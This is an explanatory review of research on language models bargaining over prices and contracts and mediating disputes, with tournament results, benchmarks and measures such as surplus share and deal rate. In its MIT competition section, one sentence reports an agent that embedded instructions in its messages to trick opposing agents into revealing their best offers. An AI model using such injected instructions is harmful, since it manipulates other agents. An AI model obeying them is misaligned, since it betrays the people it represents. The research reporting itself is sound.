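# Language models as negotiators and mediators in disputes: the evidence

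## Bargaining and mediation: terms and measures

In a negotiation, parties who want different things try to reach an agreement by talking and exchanging offers. They might negotiate over the price of a used car, the terms of a supply contract, or who should pay for an order that went wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bargain for buyers and sellers, mediate quarrels, and draft statements that a divided group might endorse. Most measurements of how well they do this come from simulations or from people paid a few dollars to play a role. The terms used to report the results come from economics, law and the psychology of conflict.

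### Negotiation, mediation and arbitration

In an ordinary negotiation, the parties deal with each other directly or through agents such as lawyers. In mediation, a third party helps them communicate and look for their own solution but cannot impose one, according to UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on international trade law. An arbitrator, like a judge, hears both sides' arguments and makes a decision that binds them. Many legal systems bar a mediator from later acting as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties agree. A party that has told a mediator how little it would accept is unlikely to want the same person to rule on the case.

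Such admissions tend to come out in a caucus, a confidential talk between the mediator and one side. UNCITRAL treats caucuses as a useful part of mediation, provided that the mediator tells the other side they are happening and passes on nothing that a party has asked to keep confidential.

Mediators disagree about how far they should steer the parties. The law professor Leonard Riskin described the range of approaches in a 1996 article that the US District Court, Eastern District of New York, reprinted in *Crowd Sourcing Mediator Ethics* (2017). A facilitative mediator assumes that the parties understand their situation better than any outsider and concentrates on helping them talk. An evaluative mediator assumes that they want guidance on a reasonable settlement and provides it. Riskin's example is a dispute over $30,000 in travel expenses between a computer-services firm, Computec, and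 its customer, Golden State. A facilitative mediator might ask each company what it thinks the best, worst and most likely outcomes in court would be. An evaluative mediator might predict the ruling, suggest a figure of $12,000, or tell Computec that it should accept that amount. Riskin thought that most mediators habitually lean one way, though many mix the two.

Not everyone accepts the evaluative style as mediation. Stulberg (1997), in *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations*, argued that it conflicts with the aims of mediation and may disadvantage some parties because of their sex or race. UNCITRAL's notes take a middle position, allowing a mediator to recommend terms if the parties ask.

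The operator's written instructions do much to set a language model's mediation style, and they can combine facilitative and evaluative elements. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) told both human and AI mediators to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, which is a facilitative approach. But the same instructions listed "unreasonable demands" among the reasons to step in, and judging a demand unreasonable requires some view of the merits.

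### Deal-making and disputes

Researchers distinguish deal-making, such as a negotiation between a buyer and seller who have never met, from disputes, such as a conflict between a customer and a shop. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *KODIS*, a collection of simulated disputes with participants from more than 75 countries. In deal-making, the parties hope for a future gain and can look elsewhere for it, as a car buyer can try another dealer if the first is difficult. A dispute starts from a perceived past wrong, when one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. The two sides already have a relationship and would lose something by ending it.

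A show of anger can win concessions in deal-making, but in a dispute people tend to respond with anger and become less willing to compromise. Hale and Gratch, however, cite earlier work in which the response depended on how vulnerable the other person was. Doing well at haggling over prices therefore doesn't show that a model can handle an angry customer.

The KODIS scenario recurs in research on AI mediation. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller blames the buyer for misreading the listing and refuses a refund, and each has posted a negative review of the other. About one in five of these simulated disputes ends in impasse, meaning without agreement. De-escalation, which means reducing hostility or movement towards harmful action, is a separate goal. It can happen without a settlement, and hostility can continue after one.

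### The jobs a model can take

Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University sort the possible roles by the AI's position: in front of a party, beside it, behind it, or between the two sides. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) summarises their framework. For weighing experiments, it is simpler to sort by what the model produces and whom it serves, which gives four roles.

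A model can represent one side in a dispute, making and answering offers for a person or organisation, called the client. A mistake by the model costs the client money.

A language model can also coach one side while the human negotiates. The Harvard Program on Negotiation lists a project on ACE, a coach that spots mistakes in a user's practice negotiation and gives feedback on them. Users improved more between two rounds of practice with feedback from ACE than with no feedback or another kind of feedback.

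A model acting as a mediator serves both sides at once, and its work may start before the parties meet. *Pre-mediation* is the stage when a mediator learns about the dispute, what each person cares about and how they feel about negotiating. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that does this through conversation. Its developers compared it with a human mediator in two studies of people preparing for a conflict with a roommate.

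In the remaining job, drafting text for a group, the model reads many people's opinions and writes a common-ground statement, meant to be endorsed by as many of them as possible. There are no offers to accept or refuse, so the usual measure is how many members endorse the statement.

### Measuring a bargain over price

Before talks begin, a sensible negotiator identifies their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what they will do if the talks fail. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) lists the BATNA among the basics of preparation. It determines the reservation price, the worst price a party will accept. Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle and a neighbour has already offered her 60. Her reservation price is 60, because she has no reason to take less from anyone else. Another buyer could get an equally good bicycle from a shop for 100, so he will pay her at most 100.

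The range between the two reservation prices is the zone of possible agreement, here 60 to 100. Any price inside it leaves neither side worse off than its fallback. The width of the zone, 40, is the surplus, the total gain that the sale creates. If they agree on 88, the seller is 28 better off than with the neighbour's offer and the buyer is 12 better off than at the shop. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define each side's surplus share as its gain divided by the whole surplus. With *s* for the seller's reservation price, *b* for the buyer's and *p* for the agreed price:

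- seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s) = 28 / 40 = 70%
- buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s) = 12 / 40 = 30%

Economists have competing theories about whether 70 to 30 is a fair division. The share shows how the surplus was divided, which the price alone does not. If the shop had been selling for 90, the same price of 88 would have given the seller 28 of a surplus of 30, or 93%. Calculating the share requires both reservation prices, which real negotiators keep to themselves. This is largely why this research relies on simulations, where the experimenter assigns those prices.

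A losing deal is one that violates a party's reservation price, leaving that party worse off than with no deal. If the seller accepts 55, which is below her reservation price, she has made a losing deal, even if the conversation was pleasant. If the buyer could find the same bicycle elsewhere for 50, every possible deal would be a losing one for at least one side. There is then no zone of possible agreement, and the right result is an impasse.

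This complicates the most obvious measure of success, the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Bergemann and colleagues count every agreement, including those that leave a party worse off. They tested leading models on 600 product listings, 200 of which had no zone of possible agreement. A high deal rate is good on the other 400, but each deal on those 200 means that at least one side accepted terms it should have refused. They also track how negotiators reach their result, for instance through the concession rate, the fraction of its remaining margin that a party gives up in one round.

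### Measuring a bargain over several issues

When the parties bargain only over price, whatever the seller gains, the buyer loses. When there are several issues, they can often do better than splitting each one evenly. For example, a simplified version of the jersey dispute has two issues, the refund and the review that the seller posted about the buyer. The buyer has 100 points to divide between his goals, and he puts 70 on getting the refund and 30 on having the review retracted. The seller puts 30 on keeping the money and 70 on keeping the review up.

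| Outcome | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, review toned down by half | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, review stays up | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| No refund, review retracted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Full refund, review retracted | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The full refund with the review left up is a trade-off across issues, in which each side gives way on what it values less in return for what it values more. Both end up with 70 instead of 50. Joint gains, the combined value of an agreement to all parties, rise from 100 to 140. If each side instead insists on winning the issue it values less, joint gains are only 60.

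Hale and colleagues score real participants in the same way. Each person divides 100 points among the issues beforehand. Their score is the sum, over the issues, of the points they placed on each one multiplied by how fully they got it, from 0 to 1. Hale and colleagues also calculate a dispute's integrative potential, which is how much room it has for trading. They subtract from one the cosine similarity of the two sides' lists of points, a standard measure of how closely two lists match. Integrative potential is 0 when both sides have identical priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different things. In the example above, it is about 0.28.

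These scores are less reliable than they look. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their priorities after the dispute, their answers correlated only moderately with the original ones (0.58), so people may change their minds about what matters during an argument. The scores also depend on the value researchers choose for an impasse. Hale and Gratch score it as zero, so no agreement can score worse than an impasse. In the earlier KODIS study, participants received $0.70 for an impasse and up to $3 for a good outcome, so a settlement worth fewer than about 23 points paid less than walking away.

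### Why one score is never enough

A seller who accepts any bid at or above her minimum price of 60 will close every possible sale, which gives her a perfect deal rate, but she may get none of the surplus. A negotiator who rejects all but the most favorable terms can still have a high average payoff on completed deals, because that average excludes the negotiations that failed.

The second case comes from one of the first experiments in the field. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes models trained at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. One version of the model simply imitated human dialogues. The toughest version was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is adjusted towards those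 that score higher, and it simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. In the deals it closed with human partners, the tough version averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1, while the imitator averaged 6.2 to its partners' 7.6. But people walked away from the tough version more often, and it reached agreement in 57.2% of negotiations, against 76.5% for the imitator. With failures counted as zero, the tough version averaged 4.6 points and the imitator 4.7, while their human partners averaged 4.2 and 5.8 respectively.

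Win rates can also mislead because they don't show how much each side gained. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), models traded two kinds of resources, and the side that came out with more won. In games between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, each model won more often when it moved second, GPT-4 in 76% of decisive games and Claude 2.1 in 72%. But Claude 2.1 gained more on average when moving second, 2.45 units to GPT-4's 1.38.

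The settlement rate alone is a poor measure of a mediator, because the quickest way to raise it is to pressure whichever side is least able to hold out. Well before AI was used in mediation, Stulberg pointed out that if settlement is the only test, there is nothing wrong with a mediator who bullies someone into signing. Joint points don't reveal this pressure either. In the table above, a deal in which the seller gives up both issues yields 100 joint points, the same as an even compromise. Hale and Gratch therefore record the impasse rate, the points for each side and the joint points. KODIS adds a questionnaire on how people felt about the result, the process, themselves and the other person. Its designers cite research in which such feelings predicted later negotiating decisions better than the economic result did.

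### From purpose-built systems to general models

The Facebook model of 2017 was a small neural network trained on 5,808 human dialogues, and it could negotiate only over books, hats and balls. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used 6,682 dialogues about items advertised on Craigslist. Its system reduced each message to a simple act such as propose(price=150), chose an act in reply, and then looked up a sentence to fit it. This let the designers train the strategy for profit, fairness or long conversations while keeping the sentences grammatical, which had been a problem when reinforcement learning worked directly on words. By 2024 researchers could use general models instead of building a negotiator. Bianchi and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 a role and a goal in plain English and let them negotiate.

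Free talk made bargaining harder to measure. If a model playing the seller writes that similar bicycles go for 80, that might be an offer, a remark about the market or a bluff. Bergemann and colleagues point out that unless binding prices are identifiable, a person or another model has to interpret every transcript to work out surplus shares or losing deals. The common remedy is to keep the chat and add a formal channel for offers. Bianchi and colleagues made models put each proposal inside a labelled tag. In Bergemann's set-up, a model sends messages with one command and makes or answers offers with others, so software can log each offer as it happens.

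As a side effect, the remedy makes scores depend partly on how well a model follows instructions. Bianchi's software stopped a game whenever a model broke the required format. In a fifth of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 misread its item's production cost of 40 as a goal to sell at exactly 40, which made it look like a poor negotiator.

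## Opening offers and concessions over price

When software logs every offer in a price negotiation between two models, researchers can see how high the seller starts, how quickly each side concedes, and whether either accepts a price it should have refused. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, studied these behaviours in a tournament between five leading models from 2025. Two other studies, from 2026, examine the losses from slow bargaining and how newer models perform.

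### How a model haggles in a test

In the Yale simulator, each model starts with a private reservation price, a description of the item and a set of commands. The seller posts an asking price, the buyer answers, and they take turns for at most ten rounds. At each turn, a model writes reasoning that the other side never sees, then issues up to three commands. It can send a chat message, look up the item's past high and low prices, make an offer, accept or reject the other side's offer, or quit. Only formal offers and acceptances bind. If one side quits or the rounds run out, the result is an impasse and both score zero.

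Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with the sale of a used laptop. The seller's reservation price is $900 and the buyer's is $1,200. The seller asks $1,400, and the buyer complains that this is too much and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each side gains $150, half of the surplus. In a second example, where no price is acceptable to both sides, the buyer quits after a few offers.

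Besides stating the rules, the instructions forbid deals at a loss and tell the model to calculate its gain before making or accepting an offer. They also advise it to open aggressively, use precise numbers and make its concessions smaller as the talks go on.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle with each other. In early runs, the models sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price (the reservation price) as a target and compromised on it. The researchers largely fixed this by repeating in the prompt that the minimum was absolute.

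### Working out a concession rate

Bergemann and colleagues calculate the concession rate from two successive offers by the same side. With *s* and *b* again standing for the seller's and buyer's reservation prices, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the earlier and later offers:

- seller's concession rate = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − s)
- buyer's concession rate = (p₂ − p₁) / (b − p₁)

The laptop seller lowered its price from $1,400 to $1,150. Its reservation price was $900, so it gave up $250 of a $500 margin, or 50%. The buyer raised its offer from $950 to $1,050 and could have gone to $1,200, so it gave up $100 of $250, or 40%.

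A seller that gives up a constant share of its margin each round makes smaller and smaller concessions, because the margin shrinks each time. For example, a seller with a cost of 100 might open at 304 and give up 55% of its margin each round, the average figures for OpenAI's o3 in the tournament. Its margin starts at 204, so its next price is 100 + 0.45 × 204, or about 192. Another seller might open at 210 and give up 43%, close to the averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

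| Seller | Opening | After one concession | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 304, concedes 55% | 304 | 192 | 141 | 119 |
| Opens at 210, concedes 43% | 210 | 163 | 136 | 120 |

The seller that opens at 304 is still asking a higher price than the other seller after two rounds, although it looks more generous when judged by how far it lowers its price. Its first concession is 112, compared with 47 for the other seller.

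That doesn't guarantee a better price. Suppose the buyer accepts the first price it can afford. A buyer that can pay 200 would then pay 192 to the seller that opened at 304, but only 163 to the one that opened at 210. A buyer that can pay 170 would refuse the first seller's 192 and get the item for 141, while the second seller would still get 163. A high opening reliably raises the price only if it changes how the buyer behaves. Psychologists have found such an effect in people, called anchoring, in which the first figure named pulls the other side's idea of a reasonable price towards it.

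Real negotiators don't concede at a constant rate, and an average rate doesn't show whether they conceded early or all at once near the end. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues propose fitting an S-shaped curve to the whole series of offers, with separate scores for the timing of concessions and for rigidity.

### The Yale tournament

The five models were o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. The models in each of the 25 resulting pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The averages below are for the 400 listings where a good deal was possible, with each model's figure as buyer given before its figure as seller.

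| Model | Surplus share | Deal rate | Concession rate | Opening price as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% / 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% | 47% / 55% | 3.04 × cost |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% | 51% / 43% | 2.06 × cost |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% / 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% | 53% / 52% | 2.07 × cost |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% / 49.6% | 94.4% / 92.1% | 52% / 50% | 1.97 × cost |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% / 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% | 67% / 54% | 2.14 × cost |

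As both buyer and seller, o3 had the largest surplus share and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened far higher than the other models and then conceded fastest, but as a buyer it conceded slowest. Its high deal rate is surprising for a tough bargainer, since Facebook's tough model lost deals in 2017.

Bergemann and colleagues explain starting very high and coming down in steps as price discrimination, the practice of charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. A seller that does this finds out how hard each buyer will resist. Consistent with this explanation, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, and 67.7% from a copy of itself. Its own fast concessions kept the talks going long enough to reach a deal.

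As sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 opened at almost the same multiple of cost, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then conceded more slowly. Its surplus share was 15 points higher than GPT-4.1's, and its deal rate was 3.5 points lower. With failed deals counted as zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more of the surplus, 66.6% against 54.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem as a buyer. It gave up two-thirds of its remaining margin per round and finished in the fewest rounds. It had both the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate in the tournament, so it did not make up for poor prices by closing more deals. It took about 17% of the surplus on items where the buyer's reservation price was lowest and 30% on those where it was highest, while o3 took about 44% on both. As a seller, Flash was roughly level with GPT-4.1, so its weakness was specific to buying.

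The tournament doesn't establish that anyone deploying a model should tell it to open at three times cost. All five models had instructions recommending high openings and paced concessions, so the results show how well they followed that advice, not whether they would have come up with it themselves. High openings were correlated with high shares across the five models, but nobody varied o3's opening price while keeping the rest of its behavior the same. The correlation also depends heavily on o3, since the other four sellers all opened at around twice their cost.

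An opening offer of three times cost was also close to the original advertised price for the Craigslist items, which made up most of the catalog. The experimenters set the seller's cost for these items at 30 to 45% of the advertised price, so the advertised price was 2.2 to 3.3 times cost. Sellers who opened at twice cost were asking for less than the real owner had.

### Do sellers always come out ahead?

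Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. When a model faced a copy of itself, the seller's share was 51.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 67.7% for o3 and 70.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the seller's right to name the first price. The DeepSeek result suggests that this right helps little unless the seller opens high or the buyer concedes easily.

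How the experimenters set the prices may also have helped sellers. Both sides could look up the item's past price range, and the seller's cost was always 10 to 40% below the bottom of that range. Any deal within the range therefore earned the seller a profit, and a buyer that took past prices as a guide to fairness would tend to overpay.

Other experiments have not found the same advantage. In the 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues, the seller also made the first offer, but when neither side knew the other's reservation price, deals were on average close to the midpoint between the two reservation prices. The seller gained an edge when both sides knew both prices, as economic theory predicts for the party that makes the first offer. The experiment used the same older model for both sides, so it can't show how a stronger seller would have done.

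### When no good deal exists

On the 200 listings with no zone of possible agreement, almost every pairing correctly ended in impasse. The exceptions came mainly when o3 was the buyer, even though the sellers had explicit orders not to accept a losing deal. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below cost on 11.5% of those listings, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 9.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3.5% and DeepSeek-V3 on 0.5%. The copy of o3 acting as seller never sold below cost.

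Most of the models made more losing deals as sellers than as buyers. Bergemann and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with the seller's role, but their figures suggest a narrower problem. On these listings, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models sold at a loss only to o3. GPT-4.1's rate of losing deals as a seller was 11.5% against o3 and zero against the other four buyers, for an average of 2.3%. Testing it against only those four would not have revealed the problem.

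Where a good deal was possible, losing deals were rare, at less than 1% for every model in either role.

### The cost of delay

Companies are starting to use such agents for purchasing. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a simplified supply contract and compared them with an ideally rational pair of negotiators. The study included 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

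A seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is strong (averaging 80 units) or weak (averaging 40), but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A buyer facing strong demand has reason to hide it, because a seller who knew could charge more.

Liang and Xu also penalized delay by giving both models a discount factor, the fraction of value each side would keep with every additional round. At a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81. At 0.7 it is worth 49, and at 0.4 only 16.

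The rational benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs after every offer. When the seller goes first, it makes an offer that a buyer with strong demand will accept and a buyer with weak demand will counter. The buyer's response reveals its level of demand, and the deal closes by the second round. When the buyer goes first, the deal closes in the first round.

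The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. Delay reduced their joint gains from 95.4% of the maximum to 66.2%.

| Negotiators | Rounds | Joint gains before delay costs | Joint gains after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
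| Rational benchmark | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Liang and Xu found that delay reduced joint gains by 21 to 34% of the maximum. The loss was smallest when both sides were patient and largest when the buyer was very impatient. The flagship models used their additional rounds to find better contracts, but the delay cancelled the benefit. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% of the maximum joint gains to 50.8% once delay was counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best after delay, at 79.3%. Settling quickly was a weakness when it played the buyer in the Yale tournament, but does no harm when both sides hurry and only the total counts.

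Opening offers explain part of the delay. Sellers that went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand. On Liang and Xu's cost and demand figures, an order of 60 would yield about 83% of the possible joint gains under strong demand and 62% under weak demand, so both sides have good reason to keep negotiating.

The figure of 66.2% may overstate how much this matters to a company, because a round between two models takes seconds and the discount factors were numbers in a prompt. Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test, not as an estimate of the losses from delay. The figure would apply where each round takes substantial time or money, for example because a manager has to approve every offer.

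The same study gives another reason to doubt that sellers have a built-in advantage. With the same model on both sides, buyers took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Making the first proposal had little effect on the split. The patience that the prompt assigned to each side had a much larger effect, though a smaller one than in the benchmark. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's share was about 13% in the benchmark and 40% with the models.

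Flagship models made no losing deals, mid-tier models made them in 0.6% of negotiations, and baseline models made them in 19.2%. The baseline models' rate was high mostly because of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two that didn't reason at length before answering. Buyers made these mistakes more often than sellers, the reverse of the Yale result. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A seller here only has to check that the payment covers its costs, whereas a buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand. Better arithmetic or an automatic profit check would catch this kind of overpayment.

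### What a high deal rate hides

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a program that follows fixed rules, because when two models negotiate badly, it can be hard to tell whether one was weak or the other was strong. The paper's benchmark, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program sets its prices by formula, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. According to the TERMS-Bench website, the rules are meant to exploit eager negotiators by punishing fast concessions.

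Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,800 negotiations each. They also tested three simple rules that gave up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining margin with every offer. A selection of the results, for the negotiations in which a good deal was possible:

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Surplus share in completed deals | Surplus share with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
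| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate barely distinguishes them. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but gained much less. The rule that conceded 30% cannot understand language, but it matched the highest deal rate of any model.

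The rules test concession speed more cleanly than the Yale comparison does, because speed is what distinguishes them. The rule that conceded fastest did best, even against a program designed to punish haste. Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently didn't earn its large share as a seller through stubbornness alone, though the rules may be a poor guide to the model because, unlike it, they don't react to anything.

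In TERMS-Bench, each model faced 600 negotiations where no good deal existed, and only Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to a deal, once. This probably doesn't mean that newer models have solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini also made no deals in these negotiations, yet it accepted money-losing contracts in 36% of its negotiations in the study by Liang and Xu. Unlike that study, TERMS-Bench involves a single price, requires no forecast of revenue, and doesn't use o3 as the opponent.

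Zhang and colleagues calculated that the top models earned about 77% of what the best available strategy would have earned against their program. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds on the program's hidden characteristics at every round closed only 1% of the gap. Every model also did slightly worse when the program's messages contained truthful hints about its stance. The researchers attribute this to models conceding too much in response to a friendly tone and handling pressure badly.

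These rankings don't seem to depend on artificial prices. Zhang and colleagues retested 11 models with prices and product descriptions based on Amazon listings and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The newest models in any of these price tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions do not always haggle better, as Claude Opus 4.7 took 66.0% of the surplus, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6. There appear to be no comparable public results for models released in late 2026. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, comes closest, but its agents traded books for Anthropic employees and did not haggle over prices. When the company reran those markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Liang and Xu found the reverse for one instruction, the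 patience setting in the prompt, which affected how buyer and seller divided the gains far more than a model's capability tier did.

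## Bargaining over several issues, and comparisons with people

In a negotiation over price alone, each side already knows what the other wants. When a contract also covers delivery, a warranty or a start date, a negotiator has to find out which of these the other side cares about most before it can propose a trade-off. It also has to ask for something in return. In the jersey dispute, a seller who grants the refund is only making a concession unless the buyer agrees to leave the seller's review up.

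### Reading the other side's priorities

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested whether models can use knowledge of the other side's priorities to get better deals. In the main experiments, two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty, and the researchers drew each side's priorities at random. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a list that ranked the other's priorities as critical, important or flexible. They ran each version 100 times and scored completed deals for each side from 0, the worst contract it could get, to 1, its ideal.

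| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's score by too much to be chance. The seller's own score fell by an amount small enough to be chance, and there is no evidence that the seller benefited from knowing more.

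The models had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each negotiator's beliefs about the other side's wants from the negotiator's private reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed negotiators' beliefs concerned one of the other side's top five priorities and had the correct direction.

To see what went wrong, the researchers calculated two numbers each time a negotiator revised its offer:

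- **Concession:** how far the offer moved towards what the negotiator believed the other side wanted, added up over the terms it had mentioned in its reasoning.
- **Own gain:** how far the same offer moved in the negotiator's favor on its own top priorities, on average.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants the car quickly, and cuts the delivery time from 60 days to 34. This cut is about half the range the seller was allowed, so the concession is about 0.5. If the seller also raises the price in the same offer, and price is one of its priorities, its own gain is positive and it has proposed a trade. If everything else stays the same, its own gain is zero and it has given something away. When the models made concessions, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. In the versions where only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

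Sellers conceded more than buyers. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior did not make up for it with a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price.

The list's one benefit was that when both sides had it, their deals came closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. The models could use the information to find better contracts, but the side that held it didn't receive the gain.

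Cosentino and colleagues also had both models fill in a template before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. Deals came no closer to the frontier. Among informed models, impasses rose from 13% to 20%, but this may mean little, because the impasse rate also differed between experiments with the same set-up. When neither side had the list or the template, it was 13% in one experiment and 5% in the other.

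### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) describes a much larger experiment, a competition at MIT with 278 entrants. Each entrant wrote a prompt for a language-model agent that had to be able to play any role. After a preliminary round over the price of a table, 197 agents went on to a final, where each negotiated with every other in both roles over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, about 116,000 of them in the final.

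GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and pushing for one's own interests), so a prompt could score high on both. Its ratings agreed well with those one of the researchers gave to a fifth of the prompts.

The figures below show the change in an agent's result associated with a 50-point difference in warmth or dominance, calculated from the study's per-point regression estimates. Chair results are in dollars and the others are in points. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

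| | Chair | Job | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| 50 points warmer, all negotiations | +$3 | +112 | +226 |
| 50 points warmer, completed deals | −$1* | −33 | −90 |
| 50 points more dominant, all negotiations | +$3 | +26* | −17* |
| 50 points more dominant, completed deals | +$4 | +28 | +10* |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, even though they settled for slightly less in the job and rental contracts. In both, each side got 500 points if they failed to agree, while a completed deal was worth about 2,100 points for the job and 2,700 for the rental, judging by the averages.

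Dominant agents got better terms in the chair and job exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe them as prone to impasse, but the regressions show no clear link between dominance and the deal rate in any exercise. The evidence that dominance leads to impasse is indirect: dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in impasse more often.

Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. After seeing how their agents had performed, those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant for the final.

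These effects are small, with warmth and dominance together explaining 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. Warmth was also not assigned at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The agent that earned the most points, NegoMate, was told to write a long analysis of its goals, limits and likely concessions before bargaining. Another agent came second at claiming value by putting instructions in its messages that tricked opponents into revealing their best offers.

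All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the organizers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. Some of the bargaining was very poor. In one exchange over the chair, the seller asked for $100. The buyer, who could get a similar chair at a store for $120, asked for a price closer to $120. The seller then came down to $90, and they settled on $80. In another, a seller whose prompt was both warm and dominant persuaded a buyer with the same $120 alternative to pay $126 for the chair and a cushion, which left the buyer worse off unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

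The choice of model matters because the benefit of warmth came from avoiding impasses. In every negotiation over the chair, any price from $40 to $120 was acceptable to both sides, yet the agents failed to agree about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini also closed far fewer deals than newer models in TERMS-Bench. With a model that rarely fails to agree, warmth would prevent few impasses but might still lead to worse terms. Tone may also matter less with newer models in general, as aggressive instructions had no clear effect in Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with a market run by its own models.

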